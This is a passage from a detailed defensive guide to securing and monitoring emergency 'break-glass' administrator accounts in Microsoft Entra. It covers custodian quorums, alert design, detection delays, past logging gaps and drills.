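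How the company stores the shares also affects c. A remote intruder may be able to copy a share from a custodian's laptop, but has to send or recruit someone to get a key out of a safe.

### When custodians fail together

The formula assumes that custodians become unavailable or compromised independently of one another. In a real company, they may work in the same office, report to the same manager and carry phones managed by the same system.

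Suppose there is a 2% chance that an event such as a flood at their shared office makes all five custodians unreachable at once. The chance of reaching at least three of the five falls from 99.1% to 97.2%, and such events now cause more failures than individual absences do. For theft, suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder can compromise all five together, perhaps by taking over the system that manages their phones. The risk of theft rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Adding custodians who work in the same office, or whose phones are on the same system, would hardly reduce either risk.

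It is less obviously a problem for custodians to share a manager. If one executive can tell three of the five custodians to open the safe and expect them not to ask why, that executive can get the credentials despite the rule requiring three people. An intruder who can impersonate the executive doesn't need to compromise any custodian.

A company can reduce these risks by choosing custodians from different departments and sites, and by agreeing on a way to reach them that doesn't use the company's phones or email. Each custodian should also have the right to refuse. The root key rules go further and require the volunteers to come from separate organisations unaffiliated with those running the system.

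### The root key ceremony and the jammed safe

The root key's custodians normally meet four times a year, alternating between sites in California and Virginia, to sign the data that the domain name system needs for the next quarter. Under the assumptions above, requiring any three of seven custodians would give 99.98% availability. In February 2020, the signing in California started late even though enough custodians were there.

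According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the custodians, the manufacturer was discontinuing the locks on the site's two safes, so staff arranged to replace them before the ceremony. One replacement went well, but the old lock on the other safe failed and would no longer open. That safe held the electronic equipment, including two of the devices that store the root key, so the broken lock blocked access to both the main device and its spare.

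IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) says that staff found the fault on 11 February, a day before the ceremony. The locksmith needed 20 hours to drill out the lock, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). The ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February. The custodians usually stay for only two days, but APNIC reports that three of them, the number required, could stay on.

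The domain name system kept working because IANA schedules each ceremony at least 33 days before the new signatures are needed. IANA also had a complete replica site in Virginia. A company locked out of its tenant has no such reserve of time, so a three-day delay would leave it without an administrator for three more days.

The formula doesn't account for the chance that the safe won't open. If a safe opens 99% of the time, adding custodians can't raise availability above 99%. When two emergency keys are in one safe, a failure to open it blocks access to both, so the company should store a working key at each of two sites.

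Two months later, the pandemic kept the custodians from attending. The Register reports that they lived in places as far apart as Mauritius, Uruguay and Tanzania. That distance makes it hard for an intruder to compromise several of them together, but it also meant that they all had to travel internationally to attend. Four of them wrapped their deposit box keys in opaque material and sent them to California in tamper-evident bags. They watched over a video stream as staff opened the boxes, and the ceremony produced enough signatures to cover nine months instead of three.

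IANA could get around its quorum because the quorum depends on physical locks. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes if the custodians can't come and time is running out, provided that they film the drilling and sign statements about it. Insiders can therefore reach the cards without the custodians, but the three-of-seven rule makes it difficult to do so secretly. Most companies would be wise to base their quorum on physical locks too, because a locksmith can open a jammed safe but can't recover a forgotten secret.

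### The election that nobody could decrypt

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its 2025 election because one of three trustees had irretrievably lost his private key. Its online voting system, Helios, needed all three trustees to decrypt the tally. The association's announcement, reproduced in the Cryptography mailing list's *When your security is too secure*, called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies the trustee as Moti Yung, a well-known cryptographer.

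The IACR required all three trustees to take part in decryption so that no two could work together to read the votes. heise online's *WTF* comments that collusion seemed to the cryptographers a much greater risk than locking themselves out. But under this rule, a single mistake by one trustee could make the votes unreadable.

The association held the election again and changed the threshold to two of three. Turner, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, reports that it also replaced the trustee and promised clearer written procedures. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three rule fails about 6% of the time and a two-of-three rule about 0.1%. With c = 0.05, the same change raises the chance of theft from about 0.01% to 0.7%. That seems a sensible trade-off for a society whose members know the trustees well, but it might not be for an organisation that expects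 a foreign intelligence service to approach its custodians.

A lost share is more dangerous than an absent custodian, because the loss may go unnoticed until an emergency. IANA requires the holders of its backup shares to prove once a year that they still have them. A company can test its PINs in a similar way by having each holder enter theirs during a drill, instead of asking whether they remember it.

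### An arrangement for two emergency accounts

A company with two offices and two emergency accounts could keep a safe at each office containing one key for each account, so that either safe is enough. At each site, two people can open the safe but don't know the PINs. Three others know the PINs but can't open a safe, and they report to a different manager. The inspector belongs to neither group and keeps the log of bag numbers.

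If both safes work and someone can travel to either one, the chance of getting in is 99.9% with a = 0.9. The chance of theft is 2.6% with c = 0.05, compared with 0.95% for the four-person version in the table, because each deputy is another person an intruder can compromise. A company more worried about theft than delay could use only two PIN holders, which lowers the chance of theft to 1.8%.

A business with ten employees may not have enough people for this. It could keep the keys on its premises and leave the PINs in a sealed envelope with its lawyer, provided it has checked that the lawyer can be reached by phone at weekends.

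## Raising an alarm on every use

People should almost never use an emergency account, so Microsoft tells security teams to expect no activity on it and to send a high-priority alert whenever someone uses or changes it. An administrator who signs in five times a day produces more than a thousand sign-ins a year, and spotting an intruder among them takes some knowledge of the administrator's usual hours, places and devices. A company that tests two emergency accounts every quarter needs only eight sign-ins a year, all planned. Any other sign-in means an emergency or an intrusion, so the alarm can go off at the first one.

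### Microsoft's recipe

Microsoft explains how to build the alarm in Azure Monitor, its service for collecting and searching logs:

1. Send Entra's sign-in logs to a Log Analytics workspace, the store that Azure Monitor searches. The first entries can take up to three days to arrive, so a rule created the same afternoon may have nothing to search.
2. Copy each emergency account's object ID, its permanent identifier. Microsoft also offers a search by address, but renaming the account would break it.
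3. Create an alert rule that searches the sign-in log for those IDs and fires if it finds more than zero results.
4. Choose how often the search runs, and set the severity to 0, the most critical level.
5. Attach an action group, which is a list of people to notify by email, text message, push notification or phone call.
6. When the alarm goes off, preserve the logs and work out whether the cause was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. Then check that whoever used the account did only what the situation required.

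Ready-made alarms can be weaker than this. Oort's *Break-Glass Account Successful Sign In* describes a check that finds emergency accounts by common naming patterns, so a customer who has disguised the names must add the accounts by hand. The check covers only successful sign-ins. Oort also suggests a weekly review as an alternative to notifications, but relying on that would give an intruder days to act.

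### What the recipe misses

The recipe searches only the table of interactive sign-ins, in which a person presents a credential. Entra keeps a separate table for non-interactive sign-ins, in which a program reuses an existing session or token. An intruder who stole a session from the workstation during a drill might appear only in that second table. Entra records most changes to the account in the audit log.

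| Event to add | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive sign-in | The table for non-interactive sign-ins | Someone may be using a stolen session |
| New password, passkey or temporary pass | Entra audit log | Someone may be preparing to use the account without opening the safe |
| Change to the account's roles, or removal from its restricted unit | Entra audit log | The account may no longer work, or may be easier to take over |
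| Change to the excluded group or to a Conditional Access policy | Entra audit log | An intruder may have exempted another account, or a mistake may lock this one out |
| Any change made by the emergency account | Entra audit log | It may reveal an intruder whose sign-in left no entry |
| A Global Administrator taking control of Azure resources | Entra audit log | The intruder can now reach servers, storage and the alarm itself |
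| Change to the log export, the alert rule or the list of recipients | Azure activity log, and the tenant's own activity log | Someone may be switching off the alarm |

Most of these events are rare enough that every one can trigger an alert. Changes to Conditional Access policies are more common, and a busy company may make several a week. Someone outside the team that makes these changes should check those alerts against the list of approved changes.

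A standard rule for detecting deleted log exports may miss the deletion of the Entra export. Elastic's *Azure Diagnostic Settings Deleted* describes a rule that looks for deletions within an Azure resource group, a container for cloud resources. The rule fires only if the group has had no such deletion in the previous seven days, because automated systems often delete these settings when they rebuild something. The Entra export belongs to the whole tenant, not to a resource group, so a security team should delete a test export and see whether its rule fires.

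### Why failed attempts matter

Microsoft's sample search doesn't filter by result, so it also counts failed sign-ins. These are worth counting because, as Microsoft notes, a sign-in that stops at the MFA prompt can mean that an attacker has the password but can't pass the second check. The owner of an everyday account may have left a phone at home, but when this happens on an emergency account, someone has probably obtained a password from the safe, and only the hardware key is still protecting the tenant.

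Until 11 April 2025, even a log entry that looked like a wrong password could come from an intruder who had the right one. *Full Disclosure, GraphGhost* (2025), by nyxgeek, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes through the security company TrustedSec, describes how Entra checked the password before it checked other parts of a request. If an intruder deliberately got one of those other parts wrong, the error message revealed that the password was right, but the log recorded only a failure. Microsoft fixed the problem by adding the password result to the entry's details.

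In 2024, another fault left the final error results of some MFA attempts out of some customers' sign-in logs for nearly six weeks, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024). A rule that waits for one error code could have missed those attempts. Counting every entry removes the dependence on that code.

The drawback of raising an alarm on every attempt is noise from password sprayers, who may guess an address such as "breakglass" without knowing anything about the company. A team could have the alarm phone someone for a successful sign-in or an interrupted MFA check, and send a message for an ordinary wrong password. Somebody should still read that message the same day. The message is more informative if the account has an address that nobody would guess, because whoever tried it has probably seen the directory.

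### How long detection takes

The time from an intruder's sign-in to a useful human reaction has three parts:

detection time = log delay + wait for the search to run + human response

The log delay is the hardest to estimate. Microsoft gives no fixed figure for Entra. It says that resource logs usually reach Azure Monitor within 3 to 10 minutes and activity logs within 3 to 20, but doesn't list Entra sign-ins separately. ogmini (2025), a practitioner who timed a few events in one tenant, saw sign-ins appear on Entra's own log pages after about four minutes and account changes after one or two. Logs may take longer to reach a workspace. gone2 (2023) reported on Microsoft's support forum waiting half an hour for a failed sign-in to appear, although a volunteer replied that this was rare.

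The delay before a log search runs depends on the tool. Microsoft's *Create a simple log search alert* describes an Azure Monitor rule that evaluates results every minute and can fire on every matching entry. According to Microsoft, its security monitoring service, Microsoft Sentinel, has near-real-time rules that run every minute with a built-in delay of two minutes. Sentinel's ordinary scheduled rules have a built-in delay of five minutes. Microsoft now recommends newer rules called custom detections, which also come in a real-time version.

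The table adds up three cases, in minutes. It takes the longest wait for each search, and the human response times are assumptions.

| Stage | Fast alarm, staff on duty | Search every 5 minutes, staff on call | Search every 15 minutes, at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log delay | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Wait for the search | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Someone answers and finds out whether the use is legitimate | 5 | 15 | 45 |
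| Total | 12 | 30 | 90 |

Checking for use of a break-glass account every minute instead of every 15 minutes saves at most 14 minutes. Waking someone with a phone call instead of sending an email they won't read until morning could save hours, so an organisation should set up phone alerts before it buys a faster monitoring tool.

A search that looks back over too short a period can miss an event that is logged late. Microsoft gives the example of a Sentinel rule that runs every five minutes and looks back five minutes. If an event happens just before one search but reaches the log two minutes later, that search misses it, and by the next search it is too old to be included. Near-real-time rules avoid this by using the time the entry arrived rather than the time the event happened. Azure Monitor retries its searches when data is late, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot log search alerts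 in Azure Monitor*. A team using scheduled rules can look back over several hours. It may then get the same alarm more than once, but this hardly matters for an account that is rarely used.

### What an intruder can do in 20 minutes

An intruder can do a lot before anyone answers the phone, as an intrusion in 2026 showed. *No single pane of glass* (Graslie, 2026) describes how an intruder took over an Azure tenant that the cloud security company Sysdig was monitoring. The intruder used an application's leaked credential rather than an emergency account. An administrator had long ago allowed that application to assign any role in the directory.

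The first successful sign-in came at 03:27. About two and a half minutes later, the application made itself a Global Administrator. Over the next 20 minutes, the intruder added new secrets to 26 applications, each giving a separate way back in. The published timeline then shows nothing until 04:32, when the intruder took control of all the tenant's Azure resources with a single request. Within about two minutes, the intruder copied the keys to four storage accounts and to the channels that carried the tenant's logs, and gained access to three vaults of secrets.

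Someone who signs in with an emergency account is a Global Administrator from the start. Working at the same pace, an intruder could take the storage, log and vault access in the first two minutes and add secrets to about 23 applications in the remaining 18. The fast alarm in the table would bring a response after 12 minutes, by which time the intruder would have the keys and about 13 backdoors. A 30-minute response would come after the intruder had finished everything on this list.

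The alarm therefore limits how long an intruder stays and shows responders where to start, but it doesn't reliably prevent theft. Responders who have put the emergency account in a restricted unit need about five more minutes to disable it. Resetting its password doesn't remove secrets the intruder has added to applications or invalidate the copied storage keys. In the Sysdig case, use of the storage keys would have left no record, because Azure doesn't log it by default and nobody had turned logging on.

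### How an intruder can switch off the alarm

Microsoft's instructions put the alarm in the same tenant that the emergency account controls. In the fast case above, about seven minutes pass before Azure notifies anyone, and the intruder in the Sysdig case needed only one request to take control of Azure resources. An intruder who knows about the alarm could use those minutes to disable the rule, replace the recipients' phone numbers or delete the workspace. Deleting Entra's log export may be even quicker, because that setting belongs to the tenant and not to an Azure subscription.

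A patient intruder would disable the alarm before using the emergency account, and might not need the Global Administrator role to disable it. Microsoft says creating the alert rule takes only the Monitoring Contributor role in Azure, which companies often give to people who look after servers. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of everyone who can edit the rule, the action group or the workspace, and compare it with the list of people the alarm is supposed to catch.

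The original log is much harder to tamper with. Syynimaa (2023), a Microsoft researcher, pointed out in a conference talk description that administrators can't alter Entra's own audit and sign-in logs. Microsoft keeps them for 30 days on paid plans and 7 days on the free one. Someone with read-only access can look up the emergency accounts in these logs every week or two, even if no alarm has gone off. This takes a few minutes and would catch an intruder who had disabled the alarm, though perhaps too late to limit the damage.

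Four other remedies would work sooner or cover different failures:

| Remedy | What it can still catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A log copy and an alert rule outside the tenant | Whatever Entra sent before the intruder stopped the export | Staff sign in to the outside system through the same tenant |
| An alarm when logs stop arriving | A deleted or broken export | An intruder changes the rule but leaves the export running |
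| Recipients outside the administration team | An administrator who would dismiss their own alarm | The recipients don't know what to do |
| A physical check of the seal | Use of the stored key, even with no log entry | The intruder used a copied credential or a stolen session |

**Log copy.** Microsoft explains that Entra can export its logs to several destinations at once, so an organisation can add a second copy and keep the first. In the Sysdig case, investigators could reconstruct the attack because there was an unalterable copy outside the tenant, even though the intruder had the keys to the log channels and could have disrupted the live workspace. The outside copy needs its own alert rule, or it will help only afterwards. Its alerts may also be slower. Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* says that the company's system collects some Microsoft logs on a schedule, deliberately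 stays a little behind to avoid missing late entries, and needs additional minutes to index them. An organisation can keep the fast alarm inside the tenant and use a second one outside it that an intruder can't switch off.

**Missing logs.** Emergency accounts normally produce no log entries, so a lack of entries can't reveal that the log export has broken. To detect a broken export, the team can have a script sign in every ten minutes with a test account that has no privileges, and have the outside system raise an alarm if it sees no entry from that account for 40 minutes. The test sign-ins also let the team measure its log delay continuously.

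Some of these alarms will be false. Abnormal Security's *Account Takeover* (2026) reports that a power failure at a Microsoft data centre on 29 May delayed Microsoft 365 sign-in logs and held up Abnormal's detection of stolen accounts into the next day. Microsoft's *Azure status history* reports that another power failure in February caused log delays and "temporary alerting gaps" in the western United States. A company might also need its emergency account during such an outage, so whoever is on duty should phone the custodians about missing logs even when an outage seems to explain them.

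At least one person who receives the alarm should be someone who is not an administrator, perhaps in legal or internal audit, or at an outside monitoring company. Microsoft's sample notification is called "Notify Global Administrator", but if only administrators receive the alarm, a dishonest one can tell the others that it was a test. The outside recipient should get the alarm by phone, because an intruder with Global Administrator rights may be able to read or delete email.

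Attic Security advises responders to first ask the IT team whether someone used the account intentionally. It is safer to call the custodians too, on phone numbers the company has agreed in advance. If nobody can explain the sign-in, Attic advises responders to change the password, review and reverse what the account did, and find out how the credentials leaked. If the account has a passkey, they also need to end the account's sessions and remove any passkey they can't account for.

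The tamper-evident bags in the safe provide evidence that doesn't depend on Microsoft's logs. If the alarm goes off and every bag is intact, the intruder probably has a credential or session that the company doesn't know about, and responders should look for an extra passkey or a recent reset. A torn bag with no alarm suggests that someone has opened the safe but hasn't signed in yet, or that the logs are incomplete.

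### Logs that Microsoft lost

Security logs can go missing even when no intruder has tampered with them. In September 2024, a fault in Microsoft's internal monitoring software lost part of more than two weeks of log data, including data from Entra and Sentinel, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Business Insider quotes Microsoft warning that the gaps might have affected Sentinel customers' ability to generate alerts. A script that signs in every ten minutes might not reveal a partial loss, because its own entries could be among those that get through.

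Customers may also learn about a gap too late to investigate it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that a Microsoft Defender security product received incomplete data for nine months. Microsoft fixed the fault on 30 November 2025 but did not tell customers until 16 March 2026. Entra keeps its logs for 30 days and had already deleted those for the affected period, so only customers with a separate copy could check them.

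### Sign-ins that left no entry

Between 2023 and 2025, nyxgeek found four ways to test or use a password without leaving an accurate record in Entra's sign-in logs. Microsoft has fixed all of them.

| Gap | What it allowed | When Microsoft fixed it | What an alarm on every sign-in entry would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphNinja | Testing a password with no entry in the victim's log | March or May 2024 | Stayed silent |
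| GraphGhost | Confirming a password behind an entry marked as a failure | 11 April 2025 | Gone off, but with no sign that the password was right |
| GraphGoblin | Getting a working access token with no entry | The fix began rolling out by 21 November 2025 | Stayed silent |
| A fourth, unnamed gap | Getting a working access token with no entry | Early October 2025 | Stayed silent |

GraphNinja worked because an intruder could send the victim's username and a guessed password to an unrelated tenant. Entra's reply showed whether the password was right, but neither tenant recorded the attempt. *Full Disclosure* (nyxgeek, 2024) says Microsoft closed the case on 11 March 2024, while the researcher's later summary dates the fix to May. An intruder who found a password this way still had to sign in normally to use it, which would have set off the alarm.

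The two gaps from 2025 were more serious, because an intruder would receive a token and could start work at once. nyxgeek (2026), in *Full Disclosure*, got these tokens by making one field of the sign-in request far too long, and suspects that the oversized text didn't fit in Microsoft's log database, which then discarded the whole entry. To check that the entries were missing, nyxgeek made a normal request before and after several hidden ones. Only the normal requests reached the Log Analytics workspace, so Microsoft's recipe would have missed the hidden ones. nyxgeek noticed the fourth gap on 28 September 2025, but Microsoft fixed it before nyxgeek could report it. It is unknown whether intruders used any of the four gaps.

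All the demonstrations used only a username and password. If an emergency account could still sign in with a password alone, an intruder with that password could have obtained a token for Microsoft Graph and changed the directory without creating a sign-in entry. The dedicated policy that requires a passkey would probably have stopped this, which is another reason to have it despite Microsoft's advice against it.

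Defenders can look for similar gaps by comparing Microsoft Graph's activity log with the sign-in logs. The activity log records each request with an identifier for the sign-in behind it. If that identifier appears in no sign-in log, the sign-in may not have been logged. nyxgeek's first version of this search produced many false positives at a larger organisation because it left out non-interactive sign-ins and sign-ins by applications. A method published by another researcher, Fabian Bader, covered most of those sign-ins.

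The comparison works better as a daily check than as an alarm because log entries can occasionally take up to two hours to arrive, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Graph Activity Logs*. nyxgeek says that collecting this log requires Microsoft's expensive E5 licence, but Microsoft lists it as available with the cheaper Entra P1, so a company should check its own licence before ruling out the comparison.

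### Full control without signing in

In July 2025, Mollema found a flaw that could have let an intruder gain Global Administrator powers in almost any Entra tenant without signing in to it. His *One Token to rule them all* explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when communicating with one another. The older directory interface, Azure AD Graph, failed to check which tenant such a token came from, so Mollema could request one in his own test tenant and use it to impersonate a user in another.

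An intruder could have impersonated an ordinary user, listed the Global Administrators and then impersonated one of them. The hardware keys, PINs and safes protecting an emergency account would not have stopped this, and neither would Conditional Access, which didn't apply to these tokens. As with the tokens that Storm-0558 forged in 2023, the weakness was in Microsoft's systems, and customers could not have fixed it by changing their tenant's settings.

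Mollema reported the flaw, now known as CVE-2025-55241, on 14 July 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on 17 July and added further restrictions on 6 August. It found no sign of abuse in its own records.

The impersonation would not have appeared in the victim's sign-in log, so an alarm based only on that log would not have gone off. Reading the directory also left no trace, because Azure AD Graph had no generally available activity log at the time. But changes usually did create audit log entries, which oddly paired the impersonated administrator's address with the name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Elastic's *Entra ID Actor Token User Impersonation Abuse* describes a rule that searches for this mismatch but warns that some legitimate operations also produce it.

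An alarm on any change made by an emergency account would have caught an intruder who impersonated that account and changed something, if the rule searched for the account's address as well as its display name. An intruder could have avoided the alarm by impersonating an everyday administrator instead. Defenders would then have had to detect the intruder mainly from the changes themselves, such as a new Global Administrator or a new secret on an application.

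## Using and testing the accounts

An emergency account would have helped very little on the two days in October 2025 when Microsoft's administration portals became hard to reach. Both times the fault was in Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that carries web traffic to the portals and many other websites.

| Outage (UTC) | Cause | What administrators had trouble reaching |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October, 07:50 to 16:00 | A software bug crashed parts of Front Door after a cleanup operation | Services behind Front Door, apparently including the portals until Microsoft rerouted their traffic |
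| 9 October, 19:43 to 23:59 | Microsoft moved the portals' traffic back through Front Door | The Azure, Entra and Intune portals, for some customers |
| 29 October, 15:45 to 00:05 the next day | A configuration change | The Azure portal, the Microsoft 365 admin centre and some of Entra's management pages |

The times for 9 October come from copies of two Microsoft reviews, both titled *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), one on Front Door and the other on the portals. Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's notice for the later outage, and The Stack (2025) quotes Microsoft blaming a configuration change.

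An emergency account opens the same portals as any other account, so it can't open them during an outage. According to a Microsoft notice in Missouri S&T's *Azure services degraded* (2025), customers could still manage Azure resources through programming interfaces on the evening of 9 October. Everyday administrators could use these too if they knew how. The emergency workstation should therefore have Microsoft's command-line tools installed, and somebody should have practised changing a Conditional Access policy with them.

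Amazon's cloud had an outage a week before Microsoft's on 29 October. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes Amazon's as apparently the more disruptive of the two, with potential losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. An Entra emergency account could have let a company sign in during Amazon's outage if its usual Entra sign-ins passed through an identity provider hosted on Amazon's cloud. The power failures at Microsoft data centres in 2026 mattered to emergency access mainly because they delayed logs and alerts.

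Nobody appears to publish figures on how often companies use these accounts. The lockouts reported on Microsoft's forum came from the customers' own policies and lasted two or three weeks, much longer than any of these outages. A company is more likely to need the account after a mistake by one of its own administrators than after a failure at Microsoft.

### The procedure for a real use

CSA-in-a-Box's *Break-Glass Access Runbook*, a template from an open-source Azure project, allows the envelope to be opened only after someone has declared a top-priority incident and there is proof that the normal route has failed. An operator works at the keyboard while a witness records every command and its result. The witness can stop the operator at any time. A third person, the incident commander, decides what they may do. The session ends after four hours unless the security team extends it.

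The template forbids changes to Conditional Access while the account is in use, so a company that copied it couldn't repair a lockout caused by a faulty policy. The operator should be allowed to change only the policy that caused the lockout. The template's ban on changing how long logs are kept is sensible because, according to the template, attackers often make this change and it also often happens by accident.

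With that correction, and the storage arrangements described earlier, a real use could go like this:

1. The head of security or a named deputy declares the emergency. This person doesn't operate the account, so nobody can both authorise its use and carry it out.
2. Two administrators try their ordinary accounts on different computers and networks. They also ask whether any colleague is still signed in, because an open session may be enough to undo a bad change. Somebody checks Microsoft's status page.
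3. The custodians bring the key and the PIN, and the inspector checks the bag.
4. The operator signs in to one account on the emergency workstation. The other account's key stays sealed.
5. The operator makes the smallest repair that lets an ordinary administrator back in. Switching a policy to report-only is better than deleting it, because the settings remain available for the review.
6. An ordinary administrator takes over. The operator signs out, and the administrator ends the account's remaining sessions, including any in command-line tools. If the account is in a restricted unit, the administrator has to take it out first and put it back afterwards.
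7. The custodians change the PIN and any password, check the registered passkeys and seal the key in a new bag.
8. Someone who took no part compares the witness's record with the logs.

CSA-in-a-Box allows five business days for the review. Entra's free plan keeps logs for only seven days, so the team should save them on the day of the emergency.

### An invented lockout, minute by minute

Suppose an administrator tries to block sign-ins from abroad but selects the wrong list of countries and blocks the company's home country. The policy excludes both emergency accounts.

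| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The administrator enforces the policy, signs out and goes to a meeting. |
| 09:12 | The helpdesk takes its third call about a blocked sign-in and phones the administrators. |
| 09:20 | Two administrators fail to sign in from different computers. Nobody has an open session, and Microsoft reports no outage. |
| 09:26 | The head of security declares an emergency, sets a limit of one hour and phones the outside monitoring company. |
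| 09:31 | A custodian opens the safe, and the inspector checks the number on the bag. |
| 09:44 | The PIN holder arrives. The operator signs in, and the witness starts the record. |
| 09:49 | The operator finds the policy that changed at 09:00 and switches it to report-only. |
| 09:53 | An ordinary administrator signs in and takes over. |
| 09:56 | The operator signs out, and the administrator ends the emergency account's other sessions. |
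| 09:59 | The alarm reaches the monitoring company, which phones a custodian to confirm the sign-in. |
| 10:25 | The key is back in the safe in a new bag, with a new PIN. |

The lockout lasts 53 minutes. About half of that passes before anyone declares an emergency, and fetching the key and PIN takes another 18 minutes. A faster operator would hardly shorten the lockout. The company would save more time by requiring the helpdesk to phone the head of security as soon as two administrators can't sign in.

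The monitoring company calls a custodian even though it already knows about the emergency, because the head of security's call at 09:26 could have come from an impostor. Without this check, a second sign-in from somewhere else might also pass as part of the same repair. The review should count the sign-ins in the log and check that the witness recorded each one.

### When an intruder may already be inside

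An intruder could cause a lockout to get the emergency credential taken out of the safe. After taking over an account that can edit Conditional Access, they could block every administrator and wait for someone to use the emergency account. They would probably target the operator's session on the workstation rather than the key itself. With that session, they would go from being able to edit policies to having full control of the tenant.

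No public report appears to describe an intruder staging a lockout for this purpose. The whole company would notice the lockout, and a patient intruder who had already compromised the workstation could instead wait for the next drill. The danger is still serious enough to justify one extra check before anyone opens the safe.

The company checks who made the change that caused the lockout. Nobody can open Entra's own logs at this point, but a copy outside the tenant should show which account changed the policy and when. Someone then phones the account's owner on a number agreed in advance. If the owner denies making the change or can't be reached, the company should assume there is an intruder.

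The workstation also needs protection from the company's own management tools. *Octo Tempest* (rpeckham, 2024) presents the playbook that Microsoft's incident responders use against the criminal group of that name, also known as Scattered Spider. The group has used Intune, Microsoft's device management service, to deploy ransomware at scale. The playbook treats any system that can change an important asset as sensitive as the asset itself. An emergency workstation that accepts software from Intune is therefore no safer than Intune. Keeping the workstation out of Intune removes that risk, but somebody then has to update it by hand before each drill.

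### Using the account to evict an intruder

If an intruder made the bad policy, switching it off isn't enough. The company may need the emergency account to take back control of the tenant, which is much more work than the smallest repair and may take longer than four hours. It can keep the emergency session short by using the account to create new, clean administrator accounts, then doing the rest of the work with those.

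rpeckham's playbook covers most of the steps below, and Microsoft's responders choose among them according to the evidence. This order closes the intruder's ways back in before resetting passwords:

1. Check the emergency account's own roles and sign-in methods, because an intruder with Global Administrator rights may have changed them.
2. Create new administrator accounts with passkeys, and remove the old accounts' permissions. The emergency key can then go back to the safe.
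3. Undo any federation that the intruder set up. Until then, the intruder can impersonate any user, even one who has MFA.
4. Review every application's identity and remove permissions it doesn't need. Check Azure's firewall rules and look for roles that the intruder has taken over Azure subscriptions.
5. Review all MFA methods registered since the suspected start of the intrusion. Octo Tempest registers its own devices on other people's accounts.
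6. Restore the Conditional Access policies, including MFA for all users and phishing-resistant sign-in for administrators.
7. Require a second administrator's approval for software deployments in Intune.
8. Reset the users' passwords.

A team in a hurry could easily leave the wrong account excluded at step 6. rpeckham notes that Entra automatically excludes the administrator who creates a policy from that policy. If one person creates five policies, their everyday account is exempt from all five. The playbook tells responders to replace this exclusion with one for the emergency account.

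If the intruder has altered a legitimate federation, switching it off in step 3 also disconnects the company's own identity provider. The emergency account will still work, but staff will need another way to sign in.

Resetting everyone's password may overwhelm the helpdesk, whose staff won't know their own new passwords either. It also gives the intruder a good opportunity to phone the helpdesk and ask for a new password. rpeckham suggests having callers show a work badge on a video call, or resetting passwords in stages to spread the work.

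Octo Tempest is known to change tactics quickly in response to its victims. If responders close one back door and wait a day to look for the next, the group has time to open another. Responders should prepare the steps first, preferably on a channel the intruder can't read, and then carry them out close together.

### The 90-day drill and what it finds

Practical 365 calls the lack of testing the most common failure in emergency access. Organisations lock the credentials away and discover during a real emergency that the accounts are disabled, expired or misconfigured. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days, and also after changes in the IT staff or the organisation's Entra subscriptions. The drill should include signing in and performing an administrative task, since an account that can sign in may still have lost its administrative role.

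| Failure | How the drill can reveal it |
|---|---|
| A disabled or expired account | Sign in with every key on both accounts. |
| A new policy without the exclusion | Open the admin centres and make a harmless change, then simulate sign-ins from other places and devices. |
| A key or PIN that nobody can find | Pick the custodians at random on the day, and don't help them. |
| A plan stored only on SharePoint | Work from the paper copy. |
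| A workstation with no network | Repeat the sign-in over a mobile connection, with the office network switched off. |
| An alert that nobody answers | Time how long it takes for someone to phone a custodian. |

A successful test sign-in doesn't prove that every policy excludes the account. A policy that blocks high-risk sign-ins or foreign locations might not apply during a drill in the office, so the team also needs to check each policy's exclusions directly.

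Testing more often finds faults sooner. Suppose each account breaks about once every two years on average, and stays broken until the next test. It will be out of order about 6% of the time with a test every 90 days, and about 21% of the time with one test a year. CSA-in-a-Box calls for only one exercise a year, and allows it to be a tabletop, in which people talk through the steps without signing in. A tabletop won't detect a disabled account, though it can show that nobody knows who holds the PIN.

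A company can find faults that affect both accounts sooner, without adding tests, by staggering the tests. If it tests each account every 90 days and alternates between them every 45 days, a faulty policy that blocks both will go unnoticed for at most 45 days. Practical 365 also recommends practising the whole retrieval and sign-in under simulated outage conditions twice a year. The other drills could be simple sign-ins.

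### Drills that teach people to ignore the alarm

Microsoft advises telling the security-monitoring staff that a drill is under way. This keeps them from disabling the account or calling in many colleagues unnecessarily, but they may then never practise responding to the alarm.

Suppose a company makes eight planned sign-ins to its emergency accounts each year and has one real intrusion through them in 20 years. An analyst who dismissed every alarm as a drill would be right 160 times out of 161, and each announced drill reinforces that habit. An intruder might benefit without knowing about the drills, because the analyst would assume the alarm was another one.

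The company can follow Microsoft's advice without warning everyone by telling a supervisor on the monitoring team about the drill and leaving the analysts on duty to respond as they would to an intrusion. They phone the custodians, who confirm the drill only after the analysts have asked the right questions. The supervisor steps in before anyone disables an account or ends a colleague's session. The exact date and hour should vary, and some drills should take place at night.

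Announced drills are still useful for training new custodians. The announcement should name the account, the workstation and a time window of perhaps half an hour. Analysts should confirm the expected sign-in by phone and treat any other as real. Afterwards, somebody should compare the number of sign-ins with the drill record, in case an intruder used the account during that window.

A team could also trigger a real alarm without using the emergency credential by adding an unprivileged test account to the alert rule. Analysts could then practise every month while the keys stay in the safe. The test account needs an unremarkable name, or analysts will soon learn which alarms to ignore.

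### What hospitals found when emergency access became routine

Hospitals have far more experience with emergency overrides than most Entra users. A doctor may urgently need a patient's record that the normal access rules would hide. Many record systems therefore let staff override the rules, and the system logs the access for later review.

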